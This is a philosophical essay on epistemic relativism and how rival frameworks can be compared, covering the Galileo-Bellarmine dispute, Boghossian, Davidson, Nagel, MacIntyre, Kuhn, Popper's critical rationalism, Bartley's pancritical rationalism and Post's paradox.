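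People sometimes discover that something is relative to a standpoint. Einstein showed in 1905 that two events can be simultaneous in one frame of reference and not in another. But he did not infer this from the fact that every observer measures from some frame of reference. Observers also measure the speed of light from one, and in his theory they all get the same answer.

### Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine

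Relativists have a better argument than simply inferring that truth is relative from the lack of a neutral standpoint, and it comes from history. In 1543 Copernicus published his theory that the earth circles the sun. In 1610 Galileo announced his telescope observations, and he was soon campaigning for the Copernican view. Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, the leading theologian in Rome, held that Scripture describes a motionless earth at the centre of the universe. In 1616 the Church suspended Copernicus's book pending corrections.

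In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Rorty asked what shows that Scripture is not an excellent source of evidence about the heavens. Rorty thought that neither Galileo nor Bellarmine could have answered by separating science from religion, as people do now, because that separation came out of their dispute and its aftermath. In his view, then, calling Bellarmine unscientific relies on a later distinction. He borrowed Michel Foucault's word "grid" for a scheme that determines which statements count as evidence for which. In a passage reproduced in *Rorty and Boghossian on Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine* (2011), he wrote that "Galileo, so to speak, won the argument", and that later Europeans inherited the winner's grid. Kusch, in *Epistemic Relativism and Pluralism*, explains that Rorty saw no difference in kind between this dispute and the political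 one between Kerensky and Lenin in 1917.

Before replying to the relativist in *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), Paul Boghossian tries to make the relativist's argument more exact. He treats an epistemic system as a set of general principles about what justifies what. Galileo relies on observation, deduction and induction. Bellarmine adds revelation, which lets him believe what the Bible says about the heavens. To defend his system, either man would have to use its own principles, and the other could dismiss the defence as circular. So it seems that neither can justifiably believe that his own system is correct. The relativist argues that if there were facts about which system is correct, people ought to be able to know them, and concludes that there are no such facts.

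Boghossian rejects the claim that neither man can be justified. He thinks people may use the system they find themselves with before they have defended it, an idea close to Wright's entitlement. They lose this right only if they encounter a genuinely different system whose record is impressive enough to give them reason to doubt their own. Ernest Sosa objected that a sufficiently stubborn Bellarmine, who never doubted revelation, would then seem as justified as anyone else. In *Replies to Wright, MacFarlane and Sosa* (2008), Boghossian concedes that the right depends on whether a person has reason to doubt her system, whether or not she feels any doubt. He also calls this kind of circularity the hardest problem in his book.

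Boghossian also denies that Bellarmine had a fundamentally different system. Bellarmine relied on sight to read his Bible and to see whether the moon was half full, and he expected the Bible's text to be the same the next day. If he let Scripture overrule sight about the layout of the heavens but not about nearby objects, he needed a reason for the difference, and Boghossian could not find one. He thinks it more charitable to suppose that Bellarmine believed, on what he took to be ordinary evidence, that the Creator had revealed the Bible. Bellarmine and Galileo would then share a system and disagree about something they could argue over in the usual way.

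Boghossian repeated a false story that Bellarmine refused to look through the telescope. Vanrie and Van Dyck (2021), in *Boghossian, Bellarmine, and Galileo*, point out that Bellarmine did look, and that he consulted the Jesuit astronomers in Rome and accepted their findings. Those findings didn't settle whether the earth moves. Galileo had seen that Venus goes through a full set of phases like the moon's, which indicated that it circles the sun. But Tycho Brahe had already proposed a system in which the planets circle the sun while the sun circles a stationary earth, and it predicted the same phases.

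Galileo and Bellarmine also agreed about Scripture more than Boghossian supposed. Both thought that the Bible was true and that people could misread it. According to Kusch, they agreed that readers should reinterpret any passage that seemed to contradict a demonstrated fact about nature, and that Scripture should decide questions beyond demonstration. But nobody had yet demonstrated that the earth moves. Galileo expected astronomers to do so, and thought it imprudent to commit the Bible to the opposite view in the meantime. Bellarmine thought that observation could never single out one model, since several fitted the same appearances. He therefore kept to the reading on which the Church Fathers agreed.

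Vanrie and Van Dyck conclude that both men reasonably extended a shared tradition to an unforeseen situation, and that no absolute fact settles which way of proceeding was more rational. This is a better case for relativism than Rorty's, since it doesn't require the two men to have had separate grids. But it concerns rational procedure, and even a firm opponent of relativism can accept much of it. Boghossian, in *Epistemic Relativism*, finds it plausible that reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, as members of a divided jury do. The jurors' disagreement doesn't make the defendant's guilt relative to each juror.

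Bellarmine was not a relativist about whether the earth moves. In his *Letter on Galileo's Theories* (1615), he wrote that if there were a true demonstration that the earth circles the sun, "we would rather have to say that we did not understand" the biblical passages that seemed to contradict it than call a demonstrated truth false. He doubted that anyone would find such a demonstration, but he accepted that one would oblige him to reconsider.

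Kusch has another candidate for a fundamentally different system in mystical perception, in which it seems to a person that God is telling her something. Alston, whose work on circular arguments concerned the senses, also defended mystical perception at length. He argued that there is no noncircular proof that it is reliable, but that there is none for sense perception either. A person who trusts such experiences may well have a basic principle that her neighbour lacks, and their argument may end in deadlock. It would still be odd to conclude that God speaks to her relative to her principles but not relative to her neighbour's.

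### Does relativism refute itself?

The oldest objection to relativism is in Plato's *Theaetetus*. Protagoras taught that man is the measure of all things, so things are for each person as they appear to him. Most people think this doctrine is false. Plato argues that the doctrine makes their opinion true, so Protagoras has to admit that his doctrine is false.

Protagoras can reply that his doctrine is false for his opponents and true for him. This reply is consistent, but Harvey Siegel argues that relativists have not managed to explain how "true for him" can mean more than "he believes it" and less than "it is true". If Protagoras only means that he believes his doctrine, he tells his opponents nothing new. He might try to show them that they would accept relativism if they reasoned well by their own standards. But to do that, he must share some standards with them, including some about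 what would make a theory of truth correct.

A more formal version of the objection takes "everything is relative" to mean that every claim is true in some perspectives and untrue in others. If this claim is true in every perspective, it is a counterexample to itself. So it must be untrue in some perspective, and from that perspective, some other claim is either true in all perspectives or untrue in all of them. If people in all perspectives can agree about what is true in which, then that other claim really is true in all perspectives or untrue in all of them, and again not everything is relative.

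Hales concedes that "everything is relative" is inconsistent, but argues that its replacement, "everything true is true relative to some perspective", is consistent. This replacement allows some claims to be true in every perspective, so it does not imply that people with different standards are equally right. *Paradox and Relativism* goes further and defends a radical global relativism against the usual charges of incoherence, without trying to show that it is plausible. The purely logical case against relativism is probably weaker than its long history suggests.

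A relativist can also avoid this objection by limiting her claim to justification. Boghossian argues that she then no longer explains what she set out to explain. Suppose Galileo says that his observations justify belief in the Copernican theory. The relativist rewrites this as "they justify it according to the standards Galileo accepts". Bellarmine could agree with that, so the two men no longer disagree, and the claim is no longer about what anyone should believe.

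The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaepistemology* (2022) reports a reply to Boghossian by John MacFarlane and Crispin Wright. They argue that the rewritten sentence, if true, is true absolutely, so they doubt that Boghossian has described a real relativist. In MacFarlane's own version of relativism, Galileo's original sentence needs no rewriting. It is true when assessed by Galileo's standards and false when assessed by Bellarmine's.

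Boghossian doubts that this restores the disagreement. If one person says it is raining in New York and another says it is not raining in Chicago, they don't disagree, even if a theory of language treats one statement as the negation of the other. But the comparison isn't exact, because Bellarmine judges Galileo's claim by his own standards and rejects it, whereas nobody in Chicago judges a New Yorker's remark by the weather in Chicago.

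Boghossian's other objection seems harder to answer. One epistemic system includes the principle that certain evidence justifies a belief, and another includes the principle that it doesn't. If there are no absolute facts about justification, the first principle is false and the second is true, so the two systems are not equally correct. The relativist could reply, as Hartry Field does about logic, that such principles are policies and so neither true nor false. But Field allows that a policy can be good or bad, and people with different standards may disagree about which policies are good.

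Thomas Nagel's *The Last Word* (1997) examines the reasoning that relativists themselves rely on. Nagel argues that the claim that everything is subjective can't be objectively true, because then at least one thing would be objective. If it is only subjectively true, it doesn't rule out anyone else's objective claims. He makes the same point about attacks on reason in general. Someone who uses history or anthropology to argue that human reasoning is merely a local habit wants her audience to accept this as a good argument, so she is trusting some reasoning herself.

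Nagel's argument works well against anyone with a thesis to defend. It doesn't apply to Sextus's sceptic, who has none, and it doesn't prove that reasoning leads to truth.

### How different can two outlooks be?

Some relativists say that people with different conceptual schemes organise experience so differently that they cannot state each other's beliefs. Donald Davidson attacked this idea in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). Suppose a ketch sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ mainly in where the smaller one stands. Either the friend has misjudged the mast's position, or he uses "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. To decide which, his listener has to assume that he is right about many other things, such as that there is a boat in front of them.

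An interpreter of an unknown language is in the same position on a larger scale. Her only evidence is the sounds people make and the circumstances in which they make them. She can't work out what they mean without some idea of what they believe, or what they believe without knowing what they mean. So she has to begin by assuming that most of what they say is true by her own standards, which Davidson calls the principle of charity. If she found no agreement at all, she would have no reason to think they disagreed with her, or even that they were speaking. Davidson concludes that the idea of a wholly different scheme makes no sense, and that where schemes differ only in part, there is no clear line between a difference in concepts and a difference in beliefs.

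Nagel thought this made too much depend on what people happen to be able to understand. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he imagines people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They could not understand general relativity, and if no one else existed, a philosopher among them might argue that nothing lay beyond their concepts. He would be wrong, and Nagel suspects that ordinary adults could be wrong in the same way. The objection seems right about minds in general, but it does little to answer a relativist who cites actual disputes, such as the one between Bellarmine and Galileo, who understood each other well enough to disagree about what a telescope could establish.

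Davidson's argument therefore implies that people who disagree still share some beliefs they can reason from. It doesn't show that those beliefs are true, because the interpreter judges the speakers right by her own standards.

### More and less objective views

Bernard Williams tried to explain how people who judge from different standpoints can be judging the same world. A ripe tomato looks one colour to a human and another to a dog. An account of light, surfaces and receptors in the eye can explain both appearances, and a scientist with quite different senses could understand it. In his 1978 book on Descartes, Williams used the term "absolute conception" for a picture of the world that depends as little as possible on the peculiarities of those who hold it and that explains how their more local views arise.

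Williams saw a difficulty in this. If someone describes the world as the absolute conception represents it, she seems to be giving one more picture, the one scientists hold now. If she doesn't describe it, "the world" is only an empty label for whatever the pictures are about. He responded by treating the absolute conception as something inquiry could move towards, so nobody needs to have it already to compare views. Hilary Putnam objected that explaining how people represent the world requires notions such as meaning, which he doubted could belong to the absolute conception.

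Williams did not think that truths outside the absolute conception were only relatively true. Some of these truths require concepts that only people with a certain way of life or certain senses can have. A creature without colour vision may be unable to grasp the thought that a tomato is red, but this doesn't make the thought false from the creature's standpoint.

Nagel holds that objectivity comes in degrees. A person becomes more objective by stepping back from her view and forming a new picture that includes both her and that view, and that explains why things looked as they did. Someone who watches the sun go down sees it move. If she learns that the earth turns, she can explain what she saw and why people elsewhere are seeing the sun rise. Her standpoint is now less limited, though it is still a standpoint. Nagel adds that a more detached view isn't always better, because it can omit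 real things, such as what an experience is like for the person having it.

If Nagel is right, a person can compare two views without a perfectly neutral one. But she needs some assurance that the view she has stepped back to is better. A conspiracy theorist can explain everyone else's opinions by saying that the authorities have fooled them, but this makes her account broader, not more likely to be true.

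Perspectivists in the philosophy of science take a position between relativism and the idea that science describes the world from no perspective. In *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006), Ronald Giere compared scientific instruments and theories to colour vision, which responds to only some real features of the world, and in a way that depends on the observer. He thought scientists should claim only that the world seems to be roughly a certain way according to a well-confirmed theory. Physicists treat water as a continuous fluid when they calculate how it flows through a pipe, and as a crowd of molecules when they explain how dye spreads through it. Each model is useful for some questions and misleading for others.

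Michela Massimi argues that a scientific claim depends on the perspective in which scientists make it, but that people working in rival or later perspectives must also be able to assess whether it still meets its own standards. This condition makes it harder for dependence on perspective to turn into relativism, because a theory can fail even if nobody judges it from a neutral standpoint.

It isn't clear that this leaves a distinct middle position. Crețu and Massimi report that Barry Stroud doubted it did. He argued that having a human point of view means belonging to a community of people who know things and being committed to the world being as they know it to be, and he saw nothing distinctively perspectival in that. If water consists of molecules, a realist can say so and add that the fluid model is a useful approximation. Massimi's condition seems more valuable than the label because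 it raises the question of how people in one perspective can show people in another that they have failed.

### How one tradition can defeat another

Alasdair MacIntyre answered this question in a 1977 essay on what he called epistemological crises and developed his answer in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988). He used "tradition" to mean a body of beliefs and standards that people work out through argument over generations. A tradition enters a crisis when it stops making progress by its own standards. Its members can't solve problems they recognise as important, and their attempts only reveal further gaps and contradictions.

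They may then learn to understand a rival tradition from the inside, much as a person learns a second language well enough to think in it. They may find that the rival can solve their problems and can also explain why their own tradition was bound to run into them. If this explanation is good by standards they already hold, they have reason to admit defeat, even though nobody has judged the two traditions from outside both.

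In Galileo's time, for example, followers of Aristotle held that a body moves against its natural tendency only while something pushes it. They knew that an arrow keeps flying after it leaves the bow, and they tried to explain this by saying that the air pushed it or that the bow had given it a temporary internal force. In the physics that replaced theirs, a moving body keeps its motion unless something acts on it. This removed the puzzle about the arrow and explained why the old rule had seemed right, since friction soon stops a cart that nobody is pulling.

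Bellarmine's letter contains an argument that the new physics could answer. He wrote that the shore seems to move away from a traveller leaving harbour, but she knows that the ship is moving and corrects the mistake. He thought that nobody needs to make such a correction about the earth, because people clearly experience that it stands still. In 1632, eleven years after Bellarmine's death, Galileo asked readers of his *Dialogue* to imagine a ship's cabin below decks, with butterflies flying about and a bottle dripping into a jar. If the ship moves smoothly, the butterflies and the drops behave just as they would in harbour. So people on a steadily moving earth could have exactly the experience that Bellarmine described. Galileo had explained why the earth seems to be at rest, using observations that his opponents could make themselves.

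This removed an argument against the earth's motion but didn't prove that the earth moves, and Tycho's system could still account for the phases of Venus. More direct evidence came in 1838, when Friedrich Bessel measured the slight yearly shift in a star's apparent position, and in 1851, when Léon Foucault used a pendulum to show the earth's rotation. In *Truth in Science*, Gingerich (2004) argues that even this evidence would not have converted Bellarmine. Gingerich may be right, because a person needs a theory of motion to see what the pendulum has to do with the earth.

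Vanrie and Van Dyck would add that appealing to later astronomy begs the question against Bellarmine, because it assumes Galileo's view of what observation can establish. But Bellarmine had already accepted that a demonstration would require a new reading of Scripture, so his successors could change their minds without giving up his principles. By 1835 the Church had removed the books of Copernicus and Galileo from its list of prohibited works.

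A tradition that wins in this way has only done better than the rivals it has met so far, and MacIntyre accepted that a later one might defeat it. His method also requires people to count some results as failures. Yudkowsky's imaginary beings treat their method's failures as evidence for it, so they would never notice a crisis or see any need for a rival's explanation of their mistakes.

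## Can criticism replace the outside standpoint, as Popper held?

On MacIntyre's account, a tradition can lose an argument only if its members admit that something has gone wrong. The Austrian philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) put the willingness to admit error at the centre of rationality. He thought philosophers were wrong to demand reasons that would establish a theory, which Agrippa's trilemma suggests nobody can supply. He asked people instead to expose a theory to tests it could fail, and to look for a better one when it failed. On this view, which he called critical rationalism, being rational means being open to criticism rather than having justifications.

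As a young man, Popper heard Einstein lecture and volunteered in one of the psychologist Alfred Adler's clinics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he was struck by the contrast between Einstein's theory and those of Freud and Adler. Einstein's theory implied that starlight bends as it passes the sun, and the astronomers who looked for this effect in 1919 might not have found it. But Popper could not think of any human behaviour that Freud or Adler could not explain. He concluded that people can find supporting evidence for almost any theory, and that such evidence counts only if the theory made a prediction that could have turned out false.

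He also relied on the logical point that observing white swans cannot prove that all swans are white, however many people see, because the next one may be black, whereas one black swan refutes the claim. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he at first hoped that such observations would provide final disproofs. Because people can also be wrong about what they have observed, he had given up that hope by 1934, when he published the book known in English as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*.

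### How a theory fails a test

Suppose a student believes that a compass needle always turns when a current flows through a wire just above it. She can test this in a few minutes.

1. Her theory is that whenever a current flows through a wire, a compass needle just below the wire turns.
2. She notes the conditions: this needle is just below this wire, and a current is flowing through the wire from west to east.
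3. From 1 and 2 she deduces that this needle will turn.
4. She looks, and reports that the needle has not moved.
5. Statements 1, 2 and 4 cannot all be true. If she accepts 2 and 4, she has to reject 1.

The needle would in fact stay where it was. A current pushes a compass needle towards a right angle with the wire, and a needle pointing north is already at a right angle to a wire that runs west to east. A student who guessed this could test her new theory by turning the wire to run north and south, which would make the needle move.

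Popper used the term "basic statements" for reports, like those in 2 and 4, that something observable is happening at a particular place and time. The deduction doesn't show that these reports are true. The battery may be flat, or the needle may have stuck. The student can put a lamp in the circuit to see whether it lights, and hold a magnet near the needle to see whether it swings freely. But then she is relying on new reports about the lamp and the magnet, and on a theory about what makes lamps light. She could test those too, and no rule of logic determines where she should stop.

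Popper answered that investigators stop testing by agreement. They choose reports that are easy to test and accept them provisionally, and if someone objects, they test further. An odd event counts only if other people can repeat it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his comparison with a jury, which reaches its verdict by following rules. The court then treats the verdict as fact, although the jury may have been wrong and a higher court can overturn it. He also compared science to a building on piles in a swamp. The builders have not hit rock, but they stop driving the piles when these seem firm enough to carry the structure for now.

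Other philosophers had hoped that experience would provide a foundation. Popper knew the problem from the German philosopher Jakob Fries, whose version of the trilemma had perceptual experience in place of circular reasoning, and who chose experience as the way out. Popper objected that even "Here is a glass of water" goes beyond what anyone experiences at one moment, because calling something glass or water implies that it will behave in certain regular ways. He did not think "I see a glass of water" was safer, since other people would find that harder to check. He held that only statements can justify statements, so experience can cause a person to accept a report but can no more justify it than thumping the table can.

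So provisional acceptance does bring the regress back. Popper admitted that testing has no natural end, and that the reports at which people stop are in one respect like dogmas. He thought this was harmless because nobody was using the reports to prove anything and anyone could reopen the question. He seems to be right as long as the student only wants to find faults. She didn't need an endless series of checks to learn that she can't keep both her theory and those reports.

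A student whose observation contradicts her theory still has to decide what to give up. Popper praised the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath for saying that scientists may reject observation reports, but complained that Neurath had set no rules for doing so. If people may delete any report they find inconvenient, they can save any system. They can also save a theory by adding an exception for each failure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Hans Reichenbach raised this difficulty early on, and that Popper responded with rules of method. One rule is that scientists should replace a refuted theory with whichever alternative runs the greatest risk of refutation. The student would break this rule if she decided that compass needles always turn except under this wire on this afternoon.

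The weak point is Popper's account of experience. If looking at the needle only causes the student to say that it is still, and gives her no reason to believe it, it is unclear why she should look instead of tossing a coin. Investigators who all relied on the same toss would also agree. The obvious reply is that people who look are usually right. Popper's method needs this to be true, since otherwise tests would eliminate true theories as readily as false ones. But it is a claim about the reliability of perception, and Alston showed how hard it is to support such a claim without relying on perception.

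### Breaking out of a framework

Popper held that people always observe in the light of some theory. This makes it harder to see how they can settle disputes by agreeing on reports of what they observe, because they may be working within different frameworks, that is, different sets of theories, expectations and language that they think with.

Thomas Kuhn, an American historian and philosopher of science, made the difficulty famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, an achievement such as Newton's *Principia* that gives a research community its problems and its standards for solving them. They work on those problems rather than trying to refute the paradigm. If enough problems remain unsolved, a rival paradigm may replace it, changing what scientists count as a problem and even what their words mean. In *From Popper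 to Standpoint Theory*, Patton gives Kuhn's example of Aristotle's concept of motion, which has no straightforward equivalent in Newton's physics.

Popper replied in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, a 1970 volume edited by Lakatos and Musgrave. He granted that some dogmatism is useful, because scientists who give in to criticism too easily never discover how strong their theories are. But he rejected what he called the myth of the framework, the idea that people must share basic assumptions to have a fruitful rational discussion. He agreed that we are always prisoners of our theories, language and past experience, but only "in a Pickwickian sense", an odd sense in which the word loses its usual force. He wrote that if we try, we can break out at any time into another framework, though "a better and roomier one", and that we can break out of that one too.

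Popper thought the myth of the framework treats something difficult as impossible. He pointed out that many Hopi and Chinese speakers have learned English very well, so even great differences between languages don't prevent understanding. Physicists can also compare Newton's theory of gravity with Einstein's, because Einstein's theory implies that Newton's is an excellent approximation in most cases.

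Kuhn denied claiming that communication between frameworks is impossible. He wrote in the same volume that people in different frameworks communicate only partially, but can improve on this as far as they have the need and the patience. He objected to the idea that they can leave a framework at any time. If they could, they should have no special trouble stepping into someone else's to evaluate it, yet he hardly recognised himself in his critics' accounts. He added that Popper credited clashes between cultures with stimulating great intellectual revolutions, which would make little sense if changing frameworks were routine.

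Kuhn also rejected the label of relativist. He held that logic and observation cannot compel a scientist to choose one theory over another, but can give her good reasons to do so. Some readers had taken him to mean something stronger. Edward (2024), in *Summary of some criticisms (from others) of Thomas Kuhn on science*, reports Israel Scheffler's objection that Kuhn compared adopting a new paradigm to a religious conversion, yet offered historical evidence for his own new view of science and expected readers to weigh it. This objection counts against the comparison with conversion, but not against Kuhn's more careful position of 1970.

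Popper seems to have shown that no framework is closed in principle. A follower of Newton could learn Einstein's theory and use it to explain a discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury that Newtonian astronomers had discovered. Paul Feyerabend went further than Kuhn and denied that anyone can compare the content of such different theories, but even he accepted that scientists can refute each one through its own kind of experience.

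But Kuhn was right that people can understand another framework without being able to translate it sentence by sentence. Patton observes that Kuhn learned to read Aristotle this way. She adds that disputes between frameworks can rest on reasons even when nobody can settle them. The mathematicians L. E. J. Brouwer and David Hilbert, for instance, accepted different rules of logic, and each could say why. In *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again*, Patton notes that Kuhn openly acknowledged that some opponents of a new paradigm may never accept it.

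Popper needs to justify the word "better," just as Nagel needed to justify his more detached view, because a person who has changed frameworks judges the new one from inside it. Popper could answer that she can test whether it is better, which is a good answer for someone who accepts the results. But he complained that Marxists attributed criticism to class prejudice and Freudians attributed it to repression. People who do this could leave their framework, but like Yudkowsky's imaginary beings, they can count every failure in its favor. Popper's case therefore depends more on whether people will listen to criticism than on whether they can leave a framework, and he needed to explain why they should listen.

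### Faith in reason

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper first argued that uncritical rationalism, his name for a stricter view than his own, defeats itself.

1. The uncritical rationalist tells people to accept nothing that they cannot support by argument or experience.
2. Nobody can support this rule by argument or experience.
3. So the rule tells people not to accept it.

The second step holds even if someone offers an argument for the rule. The argument would persuade only a person who already lets arguments decide what she accepts, so it would be circular. Cíntora (2024), in *Pancritical Rationalism Re Examined*, gives the Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford as an example of an uncritical rationalist. Clifford held that it is always wrong for anyone to believe something on insufficient evidence, which raises the question of what evidence supports that claim.

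Popper concluded that a person must be willing to take arguments seriously before any argument can affect her. In the first edition he said that this willingness "must be called irrational", and he called it "an irrational faith in reason". He seems to have softened this a little later. *Politics between philosophy and polemics* (Cornelissen, 2014) quotes a later edition in which he says only that it "may be called" irrational.

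Popper didn't think the choice was arbitrary. He regarded it as a moral decision and urged people to imagine in detail the consequences of each alternative, then consult their consciences. He feared that people who put emotion above argument would end up settling their disputes through violence. Cornelissen objects that a person also needs a standard for judging the consequences she imagines. And anyone who weighs consequences is already reasoning, so she has partly made the choice the exercise was meant to help her make. Cornelissen also thinks Popper was wrong to treat everything people can't justify explicitly as irrational. Listening to arguments may be a thoughtful practice even if nobody has derived it from a principle.

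William Bartley, a student of Popper's, thought it was a serious mistake to admit that rationalism rests on faith. In *The Retreat to Commitment* (1962), he described how a religious believer could use this admission. The believer could argue that if everyone has to start from a commitment they cannot defend, and the rationalist has committed herself to reason, then he may commit himself to Christ and she has no right to criticise him for it. Bartley called this reply the *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too".

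Bartley's remedy was to stop asking for justification, even for rationalism. In pancritical rationalism, every position is open to criticism, including pancritical rationalism itself. Someone who holds this view does not have to prove her starting point, so she does not need faith in place of proof. A believer who shields his commitment from criticism can no longer say that she does the same. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bartley also suggested that critics ask whether an idea solves an important problem, whether it is consistent with itself and with science, and whether anyone has refuted it.

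Agassi (2012), another of Popper's former students, thinks Bartley was right about this. In *Critical Rationalism, Comprehensive or Qualified*, he argues that rationalists cannot live by their own standard if rationality means proof, but possibly can if it means a critical attitude. Popper had already lowered the standard from proof to criticism, so he did not need to confess to a faith as well. Agassi also doubts that the *tu quoque* was as strong as it looked. Even if everyone needs a starting assumption, it has to be strong enough to get reasoning going and perhaps should be no stronger, so people can have reasons for choosing one over another. Popper's assumption that discussion may lead to progress does well by this test, since it leaves people free to examine almost everything else. Agassi treats rationalism as a working hypothesis, which people can use without proving it or having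 faith in it.

### Post's paradox

A policy of criticising everything ought to apply to itself, but the philosopher John Post argued that it fails when it does. Bartley set out the argument in the 1984 edition of his book.

(A) All rational positions are criticisable.

(B) A is criticisable.

In this argument, a position is criticisable if someone could show it to be false.

1. The pancritical rationalist regards A as a rational position, so A implies B.
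2. She therefore holds B too, and A requires B to be criticisable.
3. Suppose that someone does show B to be false.
4. Since A implies B, A must be false if B is. So the critic has also shown A to be false.
5. But anyone who shows A to be false thereby shows that A is criticisable, which is what B says. So B is true.
6. B can't be both false and true, so nobody can ever show B to be false. This means that B is not criticisable.
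7. B is therefore a rational position that is not criticisable, and A is false.

Although philosophers call this a paradox, it need not end in a contradiction. If the argument works, A is false, and B is true because someone has successfully criticised A.

The fifth step resembles an older complaint by Watkins (1969), who examined Bartley's claim that a rationalist can meet the requirements of her own view in *Comprehensively Critical Rationalism*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Watkins charged Bartley with playing "Heads I win, tails you lose". If nobody finds an effective criticism of the policy, it survives, and if somebody does, that only proves that the policy was open to criticism, as promised. The encyclopedia answers that an effective criticism would still show the policy to be wrong. This is a good answer for A, but Watkins's charge fits B, because any successful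 attack on B would prove B true.

Bartley hoped that logicians' methods for handling other paradoxes of self-reference would resolve this one. This remains only a hope until someone says which method will work. A method that prevented A from applying to itself would also remove the feature that was supposed to answer the religious believer.

David Miller, another of Popper's followers, gave a more definite reply in 1994. He pointed out that testable theories always have some untestable consequences. If an engineer says that a bridge will bear a ten-tonne lorry, it follows that the bridge either will or will not bear one. No test could refute this, and nobody would call her dogmatic for accepting it. Miller therefore treated B as a mere statement that follows from A, not as a further position that must itself be open to criticism. He is right about testable theories, but B isn't trivial like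 the statement about the bridge. It was supposed to distinguish the pancritical rationalist from the dogmatist. Miller needs a way to tell positions from mere statements that doesn't just exempt whichever claim causes trouble.

In 2022 the philosopher M. Taliga questioned the argument's definition of criticism. As Cíntora explains, Taliga pointed out that people often criticise a position by arguing that it is false, and that such arguments can fail. If a position were criticisable only when someone could show it to be false, no true position would be criticisable. Taliga proposed that a position is criticisable if people can derive consequences from it and find out whether these conflict with something they value, such as truth. On this definition the sixth step no longer follows, because people can examine B and find nothing wrong, even though nobody can show it to be false.

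A follower of Popper might prefer a definition between these two, on which a position is criticisable if some possible result would show it to be false. A true claim about swans can meet that condition, because a black swan would refute it if there were one. But Post's argument also works against this definition, because no one could show B to be false without also showing it to be true. So the pancritical rationalist probably needs a definition as weak as Taliga's.

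Cíntora accepts that it removes the paradox but thinks it counts too many positions as rational. He imagines a creationist who reads Genesis literally and explains away each piece of contrary evidence with a new hypothesis. When someone objects, the creationist replies that he values agreement with scripture above simplicity. He has derived consequences from his position, compared them with what he values and found no conflict. If that makes him rational, then people with incompatible outlooks can all be rational by their own standards, which looks like relativism. Cíntora also quotes Imre Lakatos, who complained that there is little point in calling every position criticisable without saying what form the criticism might take.

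Taliga could reply that openness to criticism is only the first requirement of rationality. Popper's rule against rescuing a theory with endless exceptions would be a natural second requirement, and the creationist clearly breaks it. But the creationist would ask why he should adopt that rule.

Hauptli (1991), in *A Dilemma for Bartley's Pancritical Rationalism*, raises a problem that doesn't depend on the paradox. Bartley had said that a rationalist could be argued out of rationalism, much as a democracy could vote to abolish itself. A pancritical rationalist is supposed to hold every conclusion tentatively. But if she accepts a criticism of that policy, she gives it up and is no longer committed to re-examining the argument that persuaded her. Hauptli infers that she could not hold that conclusion tentatively. This seems less damaging than the paradox, because someone who stops believing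 that every position is open to criticism need only believe that at least one is not. She can still re-examine nearly everything, including the argument that changed her mind.

Criticism also has a limit that no definition of "criticisable" removes. Nagel's point about attacks on reason applies here, since anyone who tries to refute the principle that contradictions cannot be true has to treat some contradiction as a fault. Cíntora concludes that criticism cannot lead anyone to revise a minimal logic, even if people call it criticisable. He applies Bartley's own phrase, "absolute presupposition of critical argument", to the value of argument, which he thinks resembles a dogma. He also thinks the choice between Popper's frank admission of faith and Bartley's wider use of the word "rational" may be a matter of taste.

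### Diller's case for Popper

Diller sees a bigger difference between Popper and Bartley, and he prefers Popper. In *Pancritical rationalism* (Diller, 2015), he points out that Popper had written in 1945 that people can in principle criticise any assumption. On his reading, Bartley wrongly took Popper's view to be a rule that people should discard every assumption they can't support by argument or experience, apart from the rule itself. Bartley also thought Popper had accepted this rule for no reason. On Diller's reading, Popper asked people to make a moral decision to treat others as helpers in the search for truth, because they may be right. Diller says this is hard to live by, since people are tempted almost daily to dismiss arguments that irritate them. Bartley saw nothing wrong with someone adopting pancritical rationalism after tossing yarrow stalks, a Chinese method of divination,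 but Diller thinks the position is poorer for leaving out Popper's moral decision.

Diller and Agassi therefore disagree about whether Popper made the mistake Bartley found. They may both be partly right, because Bartley and Popper were answering different questions. Bartley argued that a policy of criticism doesn't have to exempt itself from criticism. Popper wanted to know what leads a person to adopt the policy, and an argument can't persuade someone who ignores arguments to adopt it, just as no further premise could make Carroll's tortoise accept the conclusion. But "irrational" seems the wrong word for the decision to listen to arguments if that decision doesn't go against any reason the person has.

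Diller also accuses Bartley of slipping back into the demand for justification. Bartley thought that people should abandon a position if the argument supporting it proves to be invalid. Diller holds that someone who has given up justification should abandon a position only if falsehoods follow from it. He is right that a bad argument can have a true conclusion. An engineer may misread a figure, infer that a bridge is safe, and be right anyway. Still, a driver who heard about the misread figure would hesitate to cross, and it is hard to see why she should hesitate if good arguments never give anyone a reason to trust a bridge.

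### Choosing between theories that have survived

Critics of Popper have often raised the driver's problem. Suppose the bridge has carried every lorry of up to ten tonnes for years. One theory is that it will go on doing so, and another is that it will do so until noon today and then collapse under the next lorry. Both theories fit everything anyone has observed so far, and the driver reaches the bridge at noon.

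If we knew that exactly one of five theories was true, refuting four would establish the fifth. But nobody has a complete list of possible theories, and for each one that a test eliminates, we can easily invent another that fits all the results so far.

Popper advised people to retain, provisionally, the theory that had best withstood severe tests, which he called well corroborated. But corroboration describes only past performance, and the theory that the bridge will collapse has passed all the same tests. Popper might dismiss that theory as contrived, but he objected to contrived theories because people use them to avoid tests, and this one is very easy to test. To use his rule to predict what will happen at noon, the driver would need some reason to think that simpler or more natural theories are more often true.

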